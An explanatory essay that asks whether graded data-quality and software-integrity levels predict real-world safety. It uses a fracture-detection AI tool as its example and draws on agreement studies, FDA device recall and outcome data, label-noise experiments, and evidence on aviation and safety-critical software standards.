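Written guidance can help assessors apply the same standard. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, the ICCs for appraisals of medical guidelines were initially between −0.09 and 0.66. They rose to between 0.43 and 0.81 after a consensus meeting, and to between 0.84 and 0.93 once the appraisers had a workbook. The appraisers had also had more practice by then, so the workbook may not account for all of the second increase.

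Automating a measure removes differences between people only if programmers interpret the measure in the same way. Jung and colleagues point out that in the ISO standards a "data item" can be either a column or a single cell, depending on the measure. If a table has 1,000 patients and five columns, and 100 ages are missing, a programmer who counts cells will find it 98% complete, while one who counts columns without gaps will find it 80% complete. Software may also be given less information than a human assessor. Pinto Neto and Pinho had a language model draft answers to PROBAST's questions, but for each study it received at most 8,000 characters of text, normally from the methods section onwards. Only one person per study then checked the answers against the full article, so the review has no measure of agreement between people at that stage.

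Outsiders can repeat the grading if the published evidence is specific enough. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual datasheets consist of open-ended questions with no assessment criteria, and that authors may answer them vaguely. They propose detailed rubrics that people or language models can apply, to guide human reviewers rather than replace them. Applying a rubric to a document still can't reveal what the document omits. The fracture tool's maker may be unable to publish its X-rays for privacy reasons, in which case outsiders couldn't check the labels. It could still publish the counts for each age band and hospital, and the grades each assessor gave before they discussed them. If one assessor had given coverage a 3 and the other a 1, a hospital would know to ask about coverage first.

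## Do higher grades go with safer systems?

Even if two assessors agree on every grade, the grades may still be unrelated to safety. A hospital that prefers a fracture-detection tool with level 3 data to one with level 2 data presumably expects it to miss fewer fractures and so harm fewer patients. The scale is valid for this purpose only if higher levels go with less harm.

### A study that would test the claim

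Researchers could test this directly by following products in use. They could take 100 fracture-detection tools, have independent assessors grade the data behind each one without knowing how well it performs, and then count the patients who go home with a missed fracture. If the scale is valid, tools with higher grades should do less harm, after allowing for other differences between the makers. Allowing for those differences is the main difficulty. A company that pays a second radiologist to check its labels can probably also afford better engineers and more testing, so its tool might be safer even if the extra checks made no difference.

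An experiment could isolate the effect of the data. One team would prepare the same pool of X-rays to levels 1, 2 and 3, train the same kind of model on each version several times, and test all the models on separate images with carefully confirmed labels. This would show how the levels affect the miss rate, but not injuries, which also depend on the doctors and nurses.

Either study needs many fractures. Suppose that tools with level 2 data miss 5% of fractures and tools with level 3 data miss 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 6,700 fractures in each group, and more if the tools within a group vary much.

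A study of whether higher grades go with safer systems would also have to choose its outcome carefully. Becker and colleagues warn against judging data by a model's score, because more realistic data can lower the score while making the system more useful. Suppose a tool finds 95% of adults' fractures and 70% of children's. It scores 95% on a test set of adults. If the maker improves the test set so that a fifth of the fractures are children's, the score falls to 90%. The data are better and the tool is the same, but the lower score would look like evidence against the scale in a study that compared grades with the makers' own scores.

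The closest published tests seem to be those of PROBAST, the risk-of-bias tool for studies of prediction models. Two teams checked whether models with worse ratings lost more of their accuracy on new patients. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, rated 556 models with a short form of the tool and compared the ratings with 1,147 later tests. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, did the same for 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury, with 245 later tests. They defined the change in a model's ability to tell patients apart as:

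change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of half the model's ability.

| Study | Median change, low-risk models | Median change, high-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Venema and colleagues | −0.9% | −11.7% |
| Retel Helmrich and colleagues | +8% | −18% |

Both teams found a clear difference in the expected direction, which is encouraging for graded ratings. But 95% of the models in the larger study were rated high-risk, so the rating set a small group apart and did little to rank the rest. In the brain-injury study, the low-risk models came from only two publications, and one family of models accounted for 127 of the 245 tests.

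The high-risk ratings in that study also came from the statistical analysis, including small samples and poor handling of missing data. The study therefore supports grading how carefully researchers build a model. It can't show whether a grade for coverage would predict anything, because all ten publications got the same low-risk rating for their selection of patients.

### Few devices have outcome data

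Anyone who wanted to link data levels to harm would first need records of harm. By 5 December 2025, the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for prospective trials of all of them:

| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
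| Results posted in the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was a benefit or harm to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead. In radiology, the fracture tool's field, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

The search probably missed some trials, because it relied on links from the FDA's web pages and an automated search of journal articles. Even if it found only one in ten of the devices with patient outcomes, the true number would be about 30, or 2%. That would still be far too few to compare several data levels, particularly since the devices do very different things.

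The trials also almost always excluded children, and only four of the 34 reported any results by age. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that, in the wider evidence companies submit for clearance, only a quarter of the clinical studies looked at age groups. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers products closer to the fracture tool. Of these, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

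Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Investors reward clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients. A trial costs money and might produce a bad result. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure how much each cause contributes.

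Follow-up can reveal serious problems. An independent evaluation cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues found that a widely used sepsis prediction model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

### Recalls as a substitute for harm

Some researchers use recalls instead, because the FDA publishes them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024:

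| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of that difference disappears after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty in each estimate is much larger than the gap between them. After adjustment, products that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone.

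*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger association. Among 950 devices, those without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The two studies cover many of the same devices, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

A recall is also an imperfect sign of harm, because a company that monitors its product closely may find more faults and recall it sooner, while a company that never checks may have no recalls. Neither study rates the data that developers used. A maker could have trained its fracture tool on badly labelled images and still run a clinical study, or used well-labelled images and run none. The recall figures give modest support for testing devices on patients before sale, but almost none for data levels.

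### What label errors do to a model

Experiments can at least show whether the defects that scales look for make models worse. Wrong labels are the easiest to study, because researchers can take a good dataset and spoil it by a known amount. *LiLAW* (2025) introduces a method for training on unreliable labels and includes results for ordinary training as a comparison. The team replaced a share of the training labels at random in ten sets of medical images. These are the accuracies of ordinary training on four of them:

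| Images | No added errors | 10% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 95.5% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 89.0% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 79.9% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| Breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) | 85.8% | 83.9% | 70.1% |

Label errors clearly harm performance, but by very different amounts. At 10% noise, the model for tissue samples lost a tenth of a percentage point and the model for skin lesions lost almost four points. A scale that required 90% correct labels for level 3 would therefore allow much larger losses in some products than in others. The results for chest X-rays went up and down as the noise increased, so differences of a point or two in this table may mean little.

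Random errors probably do the least harm. If a tired radiologist occasionally clicks the wrong button, the training data still contains many correct examples of the same type of fracture. But when all the radiologists overlook one faint type, the model learns to classify that type as normal. For this reason, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) includes three image collections whose errors arose in clinical practice, alongside collections with artificial errors.

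*GreenRFM* (2026) describes an experiment that the maker of the fracture tool could copy. The team separated labels that were certain from labels marked "uncertain". In one series of tests, it flipped growing shares of the certain labels. In others, it changed growing shares of the uncertain labels to "negative", to "positive", or to either at random. It then tested every model on clean labels. For wrist fractures, the most useful version would label each doubtful training X-ray "no fracture", as a busy department might, and then count the faint fractures the model misses.

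A test can't reveal a model's errors if the test labels contain the same errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this risk in large public collections of chest X-rays, whose labels often come from software that scans written reports for certain phrases.

### Shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong patterns from a dataset that is accurate in every field. Becker and colleagues point out that artefacts in the data can lead models to rely on accidental patterns instead of medically meaningful ones. Hospital markings on X-rays are a likely example.

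Suppose the fracture tool's maker collects 1,000 images from a trauma centre, where 60% of the wrists are broken, and 1,000 from a general clinic, where 10% are. Each hospital prints its own mark in the corner of its images. A model that reported a fracture whenever the trauma centre's mark appeared would find 600 of the 700 fractures, or 86%, and correctly classify 900 of the 1,300 healthy wrists. It would miss every fracture at a third hospital with a different mark.

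No real model would rely on the hospital's mark alone, but even partial reliance would inflate its results in the maker's tests. Perfect labels would not prevent this, and neither would requiring images from several hospitals, since the shortcut depends on having more than one. The maker would have to compare fracture rates between hospitals, remove or cover the marks, and test the tool at a hospital that supplied no training images.

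### Evidence from embedded systems

*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is the newest overview outside medicine. It covers embedded systems, in which software monitors or controls physical equipment, and identifies 16 kinds of concern about data in 27 studies published between January 2020 and February 2026. Fourteen of the studies dealt with inaccurate or noisy values, but only five dealt with coverage and three with labels, the two properties that matter most for the fracture tool.

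One of the 27 studies simulated a system that detects faults in aircraft hydraulics. As its sensors gradually drifted, the share of faults it found fell from 91.1% to 78.3%, so the share it missed more than doubled. The system learned from several sources in rounds, and removing the influence of the corrupted contributions restored much of the lost performance.

A study by Gopinath and colleagues comes closer to testing a grade. They added noise to sensor data, calculated a quality score and found a correlation of −0.95 between the score and the model's prediction error, so lower scores went closely with larger errors. But the score was made from measures of data quality, and they had deliberately damaged the data in a way those measures could detect. They conclude only that the score tracked the error in that experiment.

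They also describe how a fault can become part of the standard engineers use to judge new data. If a detector had left a faint stripe on all of the fracture tool's training images, an alarm that compared new images with the training set would treat the stripe as normal. A trusted set of images from elsewhere could reveal the problem.

Gopinath and colleagues could not combine the numerical results of the 27 studies because the studies differed too much, and one author did all the screening. Their main conclusion still seems sound. Good data can't make up for an unsafe model or poor supervision, and bad data doesn't have to cause harm if the system detects the problem and switches to a safe state. This is a reason to expect only a weak relationship between data levels and accidents, even if the levels measure data quality well.

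Judging by the scales described so far, a typical level would catch some of these defects and miss others:

| Defect | A check that could find it | Would a typical level include the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | A second reading of a sample | Often, at the higher levels |
| Errors that all the readers share | Later scans or other independent evidence | Rarely |
| Hardly any children | Fracture counts for each age group | Only if somebody has listed age as relevant |
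| Hospital marks that go with the diagnosis | Fracture rates by hospital, and a test at a new hospital | Rarely |
| Sensors that drift after release | Regular comparison with a trusted reference | Not if the level describes the data on one date |

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

If levels are only loosely connected with safety, a buyer might prefer to measure the failure rate directly. The calculation that limited the miss rate to about 7% for the 40 children's fractures works for any number of independent cases, n. If a tool finds every fracture, the highest miss rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

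(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, p is roughly 3/n. The number of cases grows quickly as the target becomes stricter, and a single miss raises it by more than half:

| Miss rate to rule out | Fractures needed with no misses | Fractures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each case must be a separate injury, and the cases must resemble those the tool will be used on. If a fifth of children's wrist X-rays show a fracture, collecting 299 fractures takes about 1,500 X-rays. A large children's hospital could collect that many, so there is little reason to accept a data level instead of a test for a miss rate of this size.

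To support a SIL for a function that runs continuously at a constant failure rate, engineers need a failure-free period about three times as long as the target interval between failures. The SIL 1 limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so they would need about 300,000 hours without one. That is 34 years for a single machine or about four months for 100 machines. SIL 4 requires at least 300 million hours. The program in Bishop's example ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which supports a limit of only one failure in 1,000 hours.

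Nobody can run such a test before putting a new system on sale. Engineers therefore rely on evidence about how developers built it.

### Did higher integrity levels predict fewer failures?

Industry has used integrity levels for decades, so there might be records that show whether they work. Some standards don't specify a particular failure rate. Carrone notes that whether a safety integrity level corresponds to a numerical range depends on the standard. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, under which the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data".

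DO-178B, a software standard used in aviation, has five levels, of which level A is the strictest. Aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry, but *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) found no public evidence of the defect rate at level A or of differences between the levels. The only comparison it cites is an analysis of aircraft code by Andy German, who found no significant difference in anomalies between levels A and B.

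This is weak evidence against the levels. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), the standard's successor, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. If the older edition was similar, German compared the two levels that differ least. Comparing A with D would be more informative. Daniels proposed a similar study in which teams would take existing open-source software, verify it to each level in turn, and count the defects found for the effort spent.

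Defenders of the standard can cite Daniels, who wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The crashes fit Daniels's observation that in most computer-related incidents, the software does what its requirements specify but the requirements are unsafe. A fracture tool that meets every requirement for adults but misses children's fractures would fail in the same way.

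In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway are not persuaded that the safety record shows the standard works, because careful companies may follow the standard and also build safe aircraft for other reasons. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Graydon and Holloway also mention criticism that the Common Criteria, the security evaluation scheme, has apparently had little effect on the number of known vulnerabilities.

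The best evidence in favour of process levels comes from ordinary commercial software. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) described the earlier evidence as equivocal, partly because a better process might remove only the easy defects. They then analysed 7,545 defects from projects at one major software firm and found that severe defects were significantly less likely at higher levels of process improvement. This is a substantial result, but the study covers only one company and counts defects rather than accidents, so it does not establish that a higher level makes a safety-critical product safer.

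### The dispute over process evidence

People who agree that a good process helps still disagree about what can be concluded from it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) treats the volume of safety-critical software in use as a sign that process-based methods work, but argues that the lack of a reliability figure for software can mislead designers. Its example is a system that fails if part C (failure rate 10⁻⁵) fails, or if both the software and its mechanical backup (failure rate 10⁻²) fail.

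Suppose engineers assume a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for the software because its developers followed a strict process. If the software and backup fail independently, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻¹¹, and part C looks like the weak point. But if the best rate they can justify for the software is 10⁻², the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of part C, and the engineers would have spent their money on the wrong part. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it took "level 3 data" to mean that the fracture tool hardly ever misses a fracture, and stopped worrying about late readings by radiologists.

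*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* proposes to get from process to prediction by treating more assurance as grounds for more confidence that a program has no faults. If an assessor is rightly 99% sure of this, there is at least a 99% chance that the program will never fail, however long it runs. Researchers would still have to find out how much confidence each level deserves. The idea is attractive for a short program that shuts down a machine, but it doesn't carry over to the fracture tool, which everyone expects to miss some fractures.

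*On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) is more pessimistic. According to the paper, there is little hope of determining at delivery whether a product is fit for safe use, because only experience in service can show this, though better standards could make that experience less costly. Its evidence is assessors' anecdotes, which confidentiality agreements kept vague, so it is hard to judge how common the problems are.

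McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, agrees that it isn't feasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents. Too much depends on the engineers, their managers and their tools, and companies interpret the same standard differently. McDermid suggests the more modest test of whether a higher level removes more uncertainty than a lower one. Experts would list the ways a safety claim could be wrong and check which of them each level's requirements rule out. They could do this first on paper, then with students, and finally with company data. McDermid suspects that some standards, such as the railway software standard EN 50128, would fail.

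The paper version would take little effort to try on a data scale. For the fracture tool, the list might include wrong labels, missing age groups, hospital marks and duplicate patients. The test would show, without involving any patients, if level 3 ruled out none of these and only added documents and signatures to level 2.

### Levels as a way to prevent known mistakes

Supporters of levels can reply that this asks too much. A checklist stops pilots forgetting the flaps, even though it can't be used to predict how often aircraft will crash. Similarly, one of the things Graydon and Holloway mean by a standard that "works" is that developers who use it are less likely to make certain known mistakes, or more likely to catch them. A required level also helps a company put its effort where the possible harm is greatest.

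This is a good defence of levels as a tool for developers. Developers don't need accident statistics to know that X-rays from the same patient shouldn't be in both the training and test sets, or that someone should check the labels. But Graydon and Holloway warn that rules based on past mistakes may not suit new technology. A ban on most backward jumps may have made assembly language programs safer, but it makes no sense for most modern languages. Similarly, rules about empty fields suit databases but may do little for a collection of images.

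The defence also doesn't help a hospital that reads "level 3 data" in a brochure. The maker's engineers may regard the level as a list of precautions, but the hospital will probably take it to mean that the tool will be safer than a competitor's at level 2. A maker that relies on the more modest meaning should not use the level to compare its product's safety with anyone else's.

Researchers could test the claim about prevention much more easily than the claim about harm. Graydon and Holloway describe experiments in which people search code for planted defects. To do the same for data, researchers could start with a sound set of wrist X-rays, remove most of the children's images, change 5% of the labels and add a hospital mark to most of the images that show fractures. Some teams would check the set by the level 1 rules and others by the level 3 rules. If the level 3 teams found no more of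 the planted faults, it would be hard to argue that the higher level prevents anything.
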